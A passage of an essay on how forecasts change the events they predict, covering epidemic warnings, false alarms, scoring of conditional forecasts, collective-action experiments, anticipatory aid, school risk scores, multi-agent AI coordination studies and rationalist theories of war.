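The legal scholar Saul Levmore accepts that the paradox is possible but doubts that it regularly leads to too little precaution. Politicians have a strong reason to prepare, because they are likely to lose office if they ignore a threat that then materialises. And if they neglect distant disasters simply because they will have left office by then, the paradox is not needed to explain the neglect. Healy and Malhotra's result fits both accounts, since voters who never think about the future would also fail to reward preparation.

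Levmore also points out that people sometimes thank a prophet whose forecast fails. If a teacher predicts that a student will fail, and the student then studies hard and passes, the student has learned something and may be grateful. The teacher can protect their reputation by saying, "You will fail unless you study more."

Some warnings lead to too much precaution. Suppose a politician warns that a neighbouring country is planning an attack, and the government buys more weapons. The neighbour feels threatened and buys more too, which makes the warning look correct, so the government spends still more. Companies that sell exam coaching benefit from a similar confusion, because a student who takes the course and does well can't know whether they would have done well without it.

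Levmore thinks that in financial markets, an expert's success can first make a forecast come true and then make it fail. If Warren Buffett says that private equity funds, which buy companies outside the stock market, are a bad investment, his followers withdraw their money. The funds can then afford only the most promising companies, so their returns rise and Buffett looks wrong. Levmore expects this effect to fade with repetition, because investors see enough cases to learn from them. Ships' captains and politicians face too few disasters for the public to learn in the same way.

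A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, and the sociologist Richard Henshel studied how this can build a forecaster's reputation. After a self-fulfilling forecast, the forecaster gains prestige, so more people believe the next forecast, which makes it more likely to come true. Aligica (2009), in *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops*, treats this "prestige loop" as the central idea of Henshel's work. The loop is hard to break from inside because, as King and Mertens observe, self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

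Henshel's loop makes Tabarrok's problem worse, because a public that chooses forecasters by their records will tend to drop one whose warnings prevented three bank runs, since the predicted runs never happened, and keep one whose warnings caused three.

### When trust settles and when it swings

Suppose a disease returns to a city every few years and would kill 1,000 people if nobody took precautions. Before each outbreak, a forecaster correctly says so. For every 1% of residents who act on the warning, 10 fewer people die, so if 60% act, 400 people die.

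Residents forget the "if" and judge the warning by the number of deaths. The share who act next time is

T′ = (1 − m)T + mV

where T is the share who acted this time, m is the weight people give to the latest outbreak, and V is the share who would act if they went by that outbreak alone. Let V be 50% after 500 deaths, and let it rise or fall by 20 points for every 100 deaths above or below that. Some people always take precautions and others never do, so V stays between 10% and 90%.

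| Outbreak | Share who act (m = 0.5) | Deaths | Share who act (m = 1) | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 400 | 60% | 400 |
| 2 | 45% | 550 | 30% | 700 |
| 3 | 52.5% | 475 | 90% | 100 |
| 4 | 48.8% | 512 | 10% | 900 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 494 | 90% | 100 |
| 6 | 49.7% | 503 | 10% | 900 |

The city is more stable when people also take earlier outbreaks into account. If they give half the weight to the latest outbreak, trust settles at 50%. If they consider only the latest outbreak, the city alternates between complacency and alarm. Until V reaches its limits, each outbreak multiplies trust's distance from 50% by 1 − 3m, where m is the weight given to the latest outbreak, so trust settles if m is below two-thirds.

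Both cities average about 500 deaths per outbreak in the long run, although the swings are worse if hospitals can cope with 500 patients but not 900. The forecaster was right every time in both cities. If residents had understood the forecast and 90% had acted on it each time, 100 would have died. Even in the city where trust settles, about 400 people per outbreak therefore die because residents misunderstand the forecast.

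A similar cycle can occur within a single epidemic, without a forecaster. In the model used in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026), people keep their distance when infections are high and stop when they are low. The pattern of infections depends on whether distancing seems worth the trouble when the disease is widespread. If it doesn't seem worthwhile even when nobody else is doing it, there is one large peak. If it seems worthwhile only while few others are doing it, there are several smaller waves, each weaker than the last. If it seems worthwhile whatever others do, the waves may shrink, or they may grow at first because people react strongly and then relax together.

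### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The city's cycle depends on people losing trust after a warning seems to have been wrong. Tornadoes are a good test of this because a warning can't affect whether one strikes. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

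Surveys suggest a smaller effect, or none. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they said they took shelter, and people had little idea what the rate was. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state but struck North Carolina instead. They found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second hurricane.

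The data on deaths are harder to dismiss than the survey answers, because people may say they take shelter when they don't. But areas with many false alarms could differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter did not measure. Perhaps one or two false alarms do little harm while years of them do a lot, which would be consistent with all three studies.

Including probabilities in warnings may help. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to treat roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. They followed the advice more and made better decisions when it came with the probability of freezing. Somebody who hears "a 30% chance" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. None of this research isolates disasters that a warning prevented, so there is less evidence for the prophet's paradox itself than about false alarms.

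### What Imperial College forecast in March 2020

The best-known modern example is *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. *Report 9* simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in Great Britain and the United States under different policies. Its most famous figures were about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with 81% of both populations infected.

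These forecasts assumed that governments would do nothing and people wouldn't change their behaviour, which the report called unlikely. "Mitigation" meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the elderly away from others. This would roughly halve the deaths, to about 250,000 in Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as were available.

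"Suppression" meant stricter measures for everyone, switched on and off as intensive-care cases rose and fell. It would lead to between 5,600 and 120,000 deaths in Britain over two years, depending on how infectious the virus was, which measures the government used and how early they began. Ferguson and colleagues warned that infections would rebound if the measures ended before a vaccine arrived.

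A week later, the British government ordered a lockdown. By March 2022, the United Kingdom had counted more than 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test. People who remembered only the 510,000 could call the forecast a huge exaggeration, although nobody had tested it. This count was higher than any of the suppression figures and lower than the mitigation figure, but the comparison is rough because new variants and vaccines had changed the epidemic by then.

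Other criticisms are fairer. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* objects that the report didn't publish its precise algorithm and based its assumptions about death rates on unpublished work by the same team. Ferguson also repeated the alarming totals in press interviews, where the condition attached to them was easy to miss. *The coronavirus response* examines the report's comparison of outcomes "without-and-with interventions". That comparison leaves out what was probably the most realistic alternative to a lockdown, in which the government does little but frightened people stay at home anyway.

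The same omission affects later claims about how many lives the measures saved. In June 2020, the Imperial team estimated that the measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May, including 470,000 in the UK (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* explains that the team subtracted actual deaths from the deaths its model predicted without the measures. If the model predicted too many deaths, the estimate of lives saved is also too high, so this method can't check the original forecast.

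Acting earlier would probably still have saved many lives. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* counts 45,130 deaths in England by 1 June 2020 and estimates about 12,000 if the measures had started a week sooner. This estimate also comes from a model, and the true difference would be smaller if people had already begun to avoid each other before the lockdown.

### Forecasts that allow for people's reactions

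Later research suggests that epidemic forecasters do better when they expect people to react. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models to deaths in 20 American locations between March and July 2020. Models in which people became more careful as deaths rose fitted the data better in at least 18 of the 20 locations.

The models without behaviour typically underestimated the number of people each case would infect at the start by about 1.3, and overestimated the share of the population that would catch the virus by about three percentage points. The virus spread quickly at first and then slowed as people grew cautious, but these models assume a constant rate of spread, so they fit a moderate rate to the whole wave. A government using such a model could react too weakly at the start and then plan for too many infections.

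*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 real forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths, made by 61 models for between one and 20 weeks ahead. Models that extended patterns in the data did fairly well for about a month. Beyond that, models of how the disease spreads did better, especially if their makers corrected them to match the latest data before each forecast. The more accurate long-range models also tended to allow for changes in behaviour and policy.

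These were only correlations, so Rahmandad and colleagues tested them by building a simple model with those features. In the model, recent deaths frighten people into being careful, and people relax as deaths fall. It ignored age, travel, vaccines and hospital data, but its forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead were still about as accurate as those of the best other models. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) illustrates why behaviour matters over longer periods. In that study, a model of New York City that left out behaviour matched the first wave but missed the second.

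Hong and colleagues also got better short- and medium-term forecasts for Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona by including behaviour. They cite a review of 276 studies of COVID-19 measures, only 38% of which tried to include human behaviour.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI can forecast societies that react, but people in these models respond only to deaths or infections, not to the forecast. A forecaster that millions followed would also have to predict how people would respond to its announcement, and nobody has tested an epidemic model on that.

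### How to judge a forecaster who changes events

Ordinary accuracy tests can mislead even when nobody has prevented the predicted event. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) proves that if a policymaker reacts to forecasts and the forecaster is unsure how strongly, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is biased.

Suppose there will be 100 cases of a disease if nobody reacts, and the government is equally likely to ignore a forecast or to prevent two cases for every case forecast. A forecast of 50 leads to either 100 cases or 0, so it is right on average but always misses by 50, giving a squared error of 2,500. A forecast of 40 leads to either 100 cases or 20, and its average squared error is 2,000, the lowest possible. But that forecast is 20 cases too low on average, so a forecaster who minimised squared error would fail a standard test for bias.

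One remedy is to judge conditional forecasts, which Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends for disasters. Climate scientists could then warn of the danger without pretending that governments will ignore it. Otherwise, they may hesitate to predict a successful response, in case the prediction makes people relax and the response never comes.

Most conditional forecasts are never scored, because only one of the conditions can happen. Even the condition that seems to have happened may soon stop matching the forecaster's assumptions. Since December 2020, the American COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has collected nearly 1.8 million projections for stated scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before new variants made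 them out of date. Hospitals can plan staffing over that period, but it is much too short to judge a forecast about the next decade.

Another remedy is to seal the forecast until after the event, but this loses the warning, as with the counterfactual oracles of the previous section. A forecaster could avoid some of this loss by publishing the warning and sealing a second number. Imperial College, for example, could have published the 510,000 and sealed its best guess of how many people would die. The sealed number would test how well the forecasters understood the public's reaction, without encouraging complacency. But it couldn't show whether the 510,000 was right, and somebody would have to keep it from leaking.

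Comparing places gives some evidence about what would have happened without a warning. If one city hires more police after a forecast of rising crime and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour shows roughly what the city avoided. Levmore notes that criminals may move next door, which would make the forecast look better than it was. Preparations in one place can also protect another, which makes them look less useful than they were. Italy prepared much less than the United States for the "millennium bug" in computers' dates and had few serious failures in January 2000, which made American efforts look wasteful. But Italian firms used software that American companies had already repaired.

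Countries also differ in too many ways to compare directly. *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a model to estimate what would have happened if each country had adopted the others' policies. The estimates depend on how well the model separates the effect of a policy from the behaviour of the people following it. Swedes kept apart largely by choice, and Britons might not have done so if they had only been asked to. Choosing at random which places get a warning would be more reliable, but officials would have to leave some people unwarned.

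In a decision market, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, traders bet on what will happen under each of several policies. The government adopts the policy with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the others. A trader can therefore bet against a policy to get it rejected and lose nothing if that works, like the forecaster who misled the minister in the previous section. As with other conditional forecasts, prices can also reflect correlation instead of causation. If a mayor evacuates a town only after secret reports of severe flood danger, traders will expect more deaths with an evacuation than without one, even though evacuating saves lives.

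Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a market can reward honesty if every policy has some chance of being chosen, and if the rewards for rarely chosen policies are larger in proportion. In the minister's case, policy A would succeed 50% of the time and policy B 25%. Suppose the minister now takes the policy with the better forecast nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The forecaster pays a penalty equal to the Brier score for the chosen policy, divided by the chance that the minister would choose it. These chances cancel out, so the expected penalty is simply the sum of the expected Brier scores for both policies:

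- honest forecasts of 50% and 25%: 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375
- a false forecast of 20% for A: 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275

The forecaster now loses 0.09 by lying, whereas it gained by lying when the minister always followed the forecast. Random choice also solves the mayor's problem if traders bet only on the decisions made by lot, because those decisions don't depend on secret reports.

But the minister takes the worse policy one time in ten, which lowers the average chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Randomising one decision in a hundred would lower it by only 0.25 points, but the forecaster would then face penalties multiplied by 100 on those occasions and might not be able to pay. A health department could accept this when deciding which towns get a reminder about flu jabs. No government is likely to choose at random whether to impose a lockdown or go to war, so the most important forecasts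 would be the hardest to test this way.

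## From an accurate forecast to collective action

Even when everybody trusts a warning of disaster, people may do nothing, because each of them would bear the full burden of acting and get only a small part of the benefit. This is the main argument that better forecasts achieve little unless people have a way to act together.

Suppose ten villages fish the same lake. A forecaster with a perfect record announces that the fish will run out in ten years, and every village believes it. Any village can cut its catch at a cost of £100,000. Each cut would postpone the collapse by five years, which is worth £30,000 to every village, including the one that made the cut.

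| Other villages that cut | Village's gain if it cuts too | Village's gain if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −£70,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £80,000 | £150,000 |
| 9 | £200,000 | £270,000 |

A village is £70,000 better off if it carries on fishing as before, whatever the others do. So all ten carry on, and the lake is empty in ten years, as forecast. If all ten had cut their catch, each would have gained £200,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever an action costs more than it returns to the person who takes it, but less than it returns to the whole group.

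A forecast could help if the villages were wrong about their own interests. If each cut was really worth £110,000 to every village, a village that learned this would cut its catch without waiting for anyone else. But if the villages already have the right figures, a more accurate forecast does not help them. They need a way to make an agreement and punish anyone who breaks it.

### A catastrophe with a known threshold

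The villages' problem changes if the fish die out suddenly once their numbers fall below a critical level. If nine villages have cut their catch and the tenth village's cut will decide whether the fish survive, the tenth has a strong reason to join in. This is a coordination problem, in which each party's best action depends on what the others do. A forecaster who can locate the threshold may do a great deal of good.

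Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 German students in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each of the ten players €0.05, so even a €0.10 chip returned less to its buyer than it cost. If the pot held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15 in a "catastrophe". Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend, to cover any losses. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

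If everyone buys 15 chips, each player ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 saves €6 on chips but triggers the catastrophe and ends up with €22.75. So nobody has a reason to cheat as long as the others keep their word. But if nobody else buys any chips, one player can't reach 150 alone and might as well buy none, which leaves everyone with €16. Both outcomes are equilibria, and talking beforehand lets the group choose the better one.

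In some groups, the players didn't know the threshold when they bought their chips. A spinning wheel set it afterwards, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Within this range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, each player gains €0.20 from the chip, far less than the €1 an expensive one costs. The ten players together gain €2 from each extra chip, so they would do best to buy all 200 and take home €30 each. But each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

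Other groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. The table shows the averages for the ten groups in each version.

| What players didn't know | Proposed target | Total pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
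| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Compared with groups that knew the threshold, groups that didn't know it pledged more chips but bought about half as many. In 16 of the 20 groups that didn't know it, the catastrophe was certain before anyone spun the wheel, and in the other four its probability was at least 80%. When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

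This is good evidence for the stabilising view, but only for one kind of forecast in one kind of game. Forecasting where a threshold lies could save a group that would otherwise fail. Forecasting the size of the loss made no significant difference, although warnings about climate change and pandemics usually emphasise it. There is also no threshold to forecast if damage builds up gradually, as in the lake that loses five years at a time.

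The forecast also has to be very precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a "dividing line", with cooperation succeeding when uncertainty was just below it and failing when it was just above. Their experiments strongly supported this. In the game with the €15 loss, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if

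15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

where W is the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. The range can therefore be no wider than about 16 chips. A forecaster who narrowed it from 100 chips to 50 would have made a real scientific advance and, in theory, changed nobody's behaviour. Narrowing it from 20 to 15 could save the group. If real negotiations work like this, better forecasting might seem useless for years and then suddenly matter a lot.

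Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can ever locate the threshold for catastrophic climate change well enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* discusses watching for signs that a threshold is near as a possible way around this problem. It reports that early experiments suggested such signs may help people cooperate.

Even a known threshold is less reassuring when there are more players. Both groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one player bought far fewer chips than promised. About one player in a hundred did this. If each party has a 1% chance of breaking its word and nobody makes up the shortfall, a group of ten has a 90% chance of succeeding, but a group of 190, roughly the number of countries in the world, has only a 15% chance.

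Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that with a known threshold and a big enough loss, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A treaty can provide the enforcement where nature doesn't. The ozone warnings of the 1980s led to action partly because the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made each country better off joining as long as most others did. The scientists' forecast could not do much until diplomats had changed countries' incentives in this way. Barrett and Dannenberg credit a treaty on oil pollution with a similar effect, since a technical standard for tankers becomes more valuable to each country as more countries adopt it.

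### Forecasts as a timetable

In some coordination problems nobody is tempted to cheat, and people only need to know what everyone else is about to do, which they can learn from a public forecast. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the revised forecast stayed roughly right for about four decades.

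A new generation of chips needs new factories, new machines to equip them and new software to make use of the extra power, and different companies supply each of these. Suppose that a chipmaker gains £1 billion from a new factory if the machines for it arrive on time, and loses £500 million if they are late. It should build if it thinks the chance of punctual machines, p, satisfies

1,000p − 500(1 − p) > 0

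which means any chance above one in three. The machine maker faces the same choice, because its machines are worthless without factories to put them in. If both companies are gloomy, neither invests and both were right to be gloomy. If a respected forecast persuades each of them that the other will probably be ready in two years, both invest and the forecast comes true. From the 1990s, the industry published detailed "roadmaps" that listed what each kind of supplier would need to deliver for the next generation of chips, and when.

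Moore's law was therefore partly self-fulfilling, but nobody knows how much the forecast itself contributed. Rival chipmakers had good reason to hurry without it, and it was physically possible to keep shrinking transistors for decades. A forecast that aeroplanes would double their speed every two years would have failed however many engineers believed it. In 2015 Intel said that its doubling time was now closer to two and a half years, although it still had as much to gain from keeping to the old timetable.

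A single public number works as a timetable because everybody should do the same thing at the same time. It can do harm when people need to do different things, like the drivers who choose between two roads. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which groups of nine AI agents had to divide their requests well to complete eight jobs. Groups that used the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average with no number in their instructions, 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.3 when each agent saw a different one. The total number of requests for the most popular option was almost the same whether the agents saw the same number or different ones, so the difference came from how the requests were spread within each group. An AI forecaster with a billion users might do better to give them different advice than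 to publish one forecast for everyone.

### Famine warnings and money agreed in advance

The 2011 famine in Somalia shows how long people can take to act on a forecast that they have no reason to doubt. Forecasters began to warn of it during the drought of 2010. According to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, deaths started to rise late that year, well before aid agencies began to mobilise, and the emergency killed about 258,000 people, just over half of them children under five. FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* estimates that deaths peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011. The UN declared a famine on 20 July.

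The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, Philippe Lazzarini, later admitted that the warnings "did not trigger sufficient early action" and said aid workers had great trouble reaching people in the worst areas (UN News, 2013). *A Dangerous Delay* (2012), Hillier and Dempsey's report for Oxfam and Save the Children on the slow response across the region, concluded that the warning systems had worked but a "culture of risk aversion" then held up the response for months, according to Mongabay's *Suffering without witnesses* (2013). A donor who pays for a famine that never arrives has visibly wasted money, while a donor who waits shares the blame with everyone else who waited. Like the villages on the lake, each donor also gains if another pays first.

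In February 2017 the UN warned that Somalia faced another famine, and IPS's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) urged the world to learn from the one in 2011. Donors paid sooner this time, aid agencies handed out cash on a large scale, and although many people still died, the UN never had to declare a famine. The forecasts had been good enough both times, so better forecasting probably doesn't explain the difference. But the memory of 2011 was still fresh and aid workers could reach more of the country, so the comparison doesn't show how much the early money achieved.

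Recent experiments with cash give better evidence. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, UN agencies agreed who would get money, where it would come from and which forecast would trigger the payments. On 4 July, forecasts of the Jamuna River's flow set off the preparations, and on 11 July the predicted water level passed the agreed threshold. The World Food Programme then sent 23,434 poor households enough money for about two weeks' food, on average a week before the water peaked in their village. In the 2019 floods, similar payments arrived 100 days after the peak.

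In *The Importance of Being Early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared these households with others on the same lists that missed out because they lacked a working account with the one mobile-payment company the programme used. The households that got the money were more likely to move people and animals to safety. They were also 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood, and three months later their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. The study was not randomised, so families with working accounts may have been better organised in other ways. The money may also have helped partly as a warning, since nobody had told the families a flood was coming.

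It also leaves open whether early money is better than the same money later. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to get cash either within days of a flood or months afterwards. Food security and mental wellbeing improved more overall in the villages that got the cash early.

These schemes work because somebody makes the difficult decision before the forecast arrives, when no donor yet knows whose money will go where. The fixed trigger doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the payments don't change how high the river rises. In the example of the city that calls in extra police, a fixed trigger made correct forecasts impossible because the police changed the chance of a riot. A single agency that already has the money also doesn't need to persuade anyone else to act.

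### Accurate scores and unchanged schools in Wisconsin

A forecast can reach the right person and still achieve little if that person can't do much about it. From 2012 to 2023 the American state of Wisconsin calculated every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk.

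To see whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk group, who were almost identical except for the label. Being labelled high-risk seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may not have helped. The comparison would also miss any benefit to pupils on both sides of the cut-off, for instance if the scores led a school to take dropping out more seriously. However, in a randomised trial in 73 schools, similar systems slightly reduced serious absence within a year and had no effect on any other outcome the researchers measured.

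Schools had the scores, and about two-thirds of districts looked at them regularly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state never told schools what to do for pupils with bad scores, or kept systematic records of what they did. The scores' accuracy may be a bad sign, because if schools had managed to help most of the pupils they were warned about, far more than 70% of the high-risk group would have graduated and the forecasts would have looked less accurate.

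Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the state could have chosen pupils for help just as effectively using facts about their schools and districts instead of individual scores. Five schools accounted for one in ten of Wisconsin's dropouts. They conclude that the bottleneck is access to well-funded schools and neighbourhoods, which better forecasting would not change. A school counsellor can't respond to a district's poverty the way a homeowner can board up windows after a hurricane warning.

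Governments could do something about most disasters, but their incentives are often weak because, as Healy and Malhotra found, voters reward relief more than preparation. This is a prisoner's dilemma spread over time, since the politician who funds the preparation gets hardly any of the benefit. The voters they studied had no trusted forecast of what would happen without preparation. If an AI system published one every year, voters might start to notice which politicians had ignored it, though nobody has tested this.

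### The dispute over whether forecasting changes decisions

In 2026 professional forecasters and their funders argued publicly about whether their work had changed any decisions. A former top-ranked trader on the prediction site Manifold started the debate with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The post criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, for putting nearly $100 million into forecasting without measurable results. It argued that charities can count the hens they have got out of cages and the lives they have saved from malaria, but nobody could name an important decision that had demonstrably improved because of a forecast.

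The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* that such decisions existed but were mostly confidential. They included AI companies' safety policies and advice to senior American security officials. In one public example, a tournament's forecast that AI systems would soon master most existing tests helped persuade a large funder to pay for harder ones. The head of the institute conceded that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream". The institute depends on funding for forecasting, and readers can't check the confidential cases. But the critic's standard is demanding, since it would be hard to prove that most research for governments had changed a particular decision.

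A third participant, the director of a forecasting consultancy called the Swift Centre, agreed with much of the criticism but drew a different conclusion. The director is a former adviser at the British Treasury and says the centre is now advising a minister's team. The director's *Why forecasting fails decision makers* describes ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and officials who would send a document back as too technical if it contained a bare percentage. Senior officials often don't know which questions to ask, so a precise answer to somebody else's question doesn't help them. In the director's experience, forecasts help most when two people in the same meeting write down their probabilities and find that they are 40 points apart. If so, a superhuman forecaster might improve decisions more by making people explain their reasoning than by being right.

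Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, blame the form of the forecasts. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether any available policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which AI systems were worse at when researchers last checked.

Others never expected forecasts to guide decisions directly. In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated* on the website LessWrong, an organiser of yearly surveys about AI progress says the surveys are meant to establish "common knowledge" of how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Moore's law gave the chipmakers common knowledge, which would not have helped the fishing villages. The organiser thought running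 the 2026 survey was only just worth the effort.

Scott Alexander is much more hopeful than most about how accurate AI forecasters can become, but he is not sure that governments will listen to them. Many existing policies have almost no support among experts, and he sees no reason why one more expert opposing them would make the difference. People already have AI systems on their phones that could quickly correct their political opinions, but they don't ask. Two AI forecasters put the chance that America and China would sign a certain kind of treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's own movement was spending heavily to bring that treaty about, and he decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. He may well be right, but a minister could use the same reason to dismiss an unwelcome forecast about a favourite project. Alexander hopes that if AI forecasters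 make some very good predictions by the early 2030s, people might gradually come to rely on their judgement.

A randomised trial, in which some officials get forecasts and others don't, would make the argument easier to settle. Nobody in the dispute could cite such a trial, though one participant was planning one.

### When AI agents act for different people

Ministers and voters may matter less if AI systems themselves start to act on forecasts. An AI agent that manages someone's budget or diary won't reject a percentage as too technical. Agents would help if people fail to act on forecasts because they are busy or bad with numbers, but they would not remove a conflict between the people they work for. Recent experiments suggest that agents have trouble coordinating even when the conflict is mild.

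Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. They built 77 scenarios in which the users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a group food order with a spending cap. In one set, between four and sixteen researchers needed more computing than their shared budget allowed. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, two-thirds took some action in teams of four, but only a tenth did in teams of sixteen.

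The clinic scenarios come closest to the problem of the ignored warning. Urgent patients needed a same-day appointment, but the calendar was full, so an agent had to move someone's routine visit. In the harder version, the facts that made a case urgent arrived in several separate calls. In 80% of the cases where a team using Opus 5 failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. In 57% of these failures, the agent handling the patient had all the facts and still didn't make the booking. Sonnet 5's failures were more often due to missing information, since an agent had all the facts in only 47% of them.

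Simple rules helped a great deal when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put urgent patients off with an alternative, to act on information that came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. With Opus 5, the success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the single agent achieved without these rules. When agents shared a computing budget, appointing a leader helped teams of every size. No single remedy worked in every setting. For group orders and bookings, giving one agent sole control of the checkout made no real difference, but preventing agents from paying before they had read their messages fixed most of the failed cases.

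The agents in these experiments had no forecasts, and their users' interests clashed only slightly, so most failures came from agents that stalled, acted too early or left the job to others. Better instructions can fix those failures but not the fishing villages' problem, because an agent that faithfully serves one village will advise it to keep fishing. A single agent for the whole lake would cut every village's catch, but the villages would first have to agree to obey it. Rival governments would find it even harder to agree to this.

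## Forecasts between rival states

Rival governments could benefit from the same AI system without obeying it. If both believed the same forecast of how a war between them would go, they might see no reason to fight it.

This hope rests on a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so two governments that reach a settlement by fighting would both have done better to agree on the same settlement beforehand. Many explanations of war show why a government might expect to gain from fighting, but not why it couldn't gain more by negotiating.

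### Why rivals should be able to make a deal

Suppose that countries A and B dispute a territory. If they fight, A will win all of it with probability 0.6, and the war will cost each side a tenth of what the territory is worth. On average, A would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer a deal to a war when A's share x satisfies

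p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This assumes that neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the territory or compensate each other with money.

Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A will not accept less than 0.7, and B will not give up more than 0.5, so no split satisfies both. If they both came to trust a forecast of 0.6, they could make a deal again. A deal is possible as long as their estimates differ by less than the combined damage war would do to them, here 0.2. Nuclear powers could disagree wildly about who would win and still have plenty to gain from a deal, because a war could do both of them far more damage than any territory is worth.

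Russia and Japan disagreed in this way in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at fifty-fifty. Japan attacked after Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Fearon concludes that Russia refused largely because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

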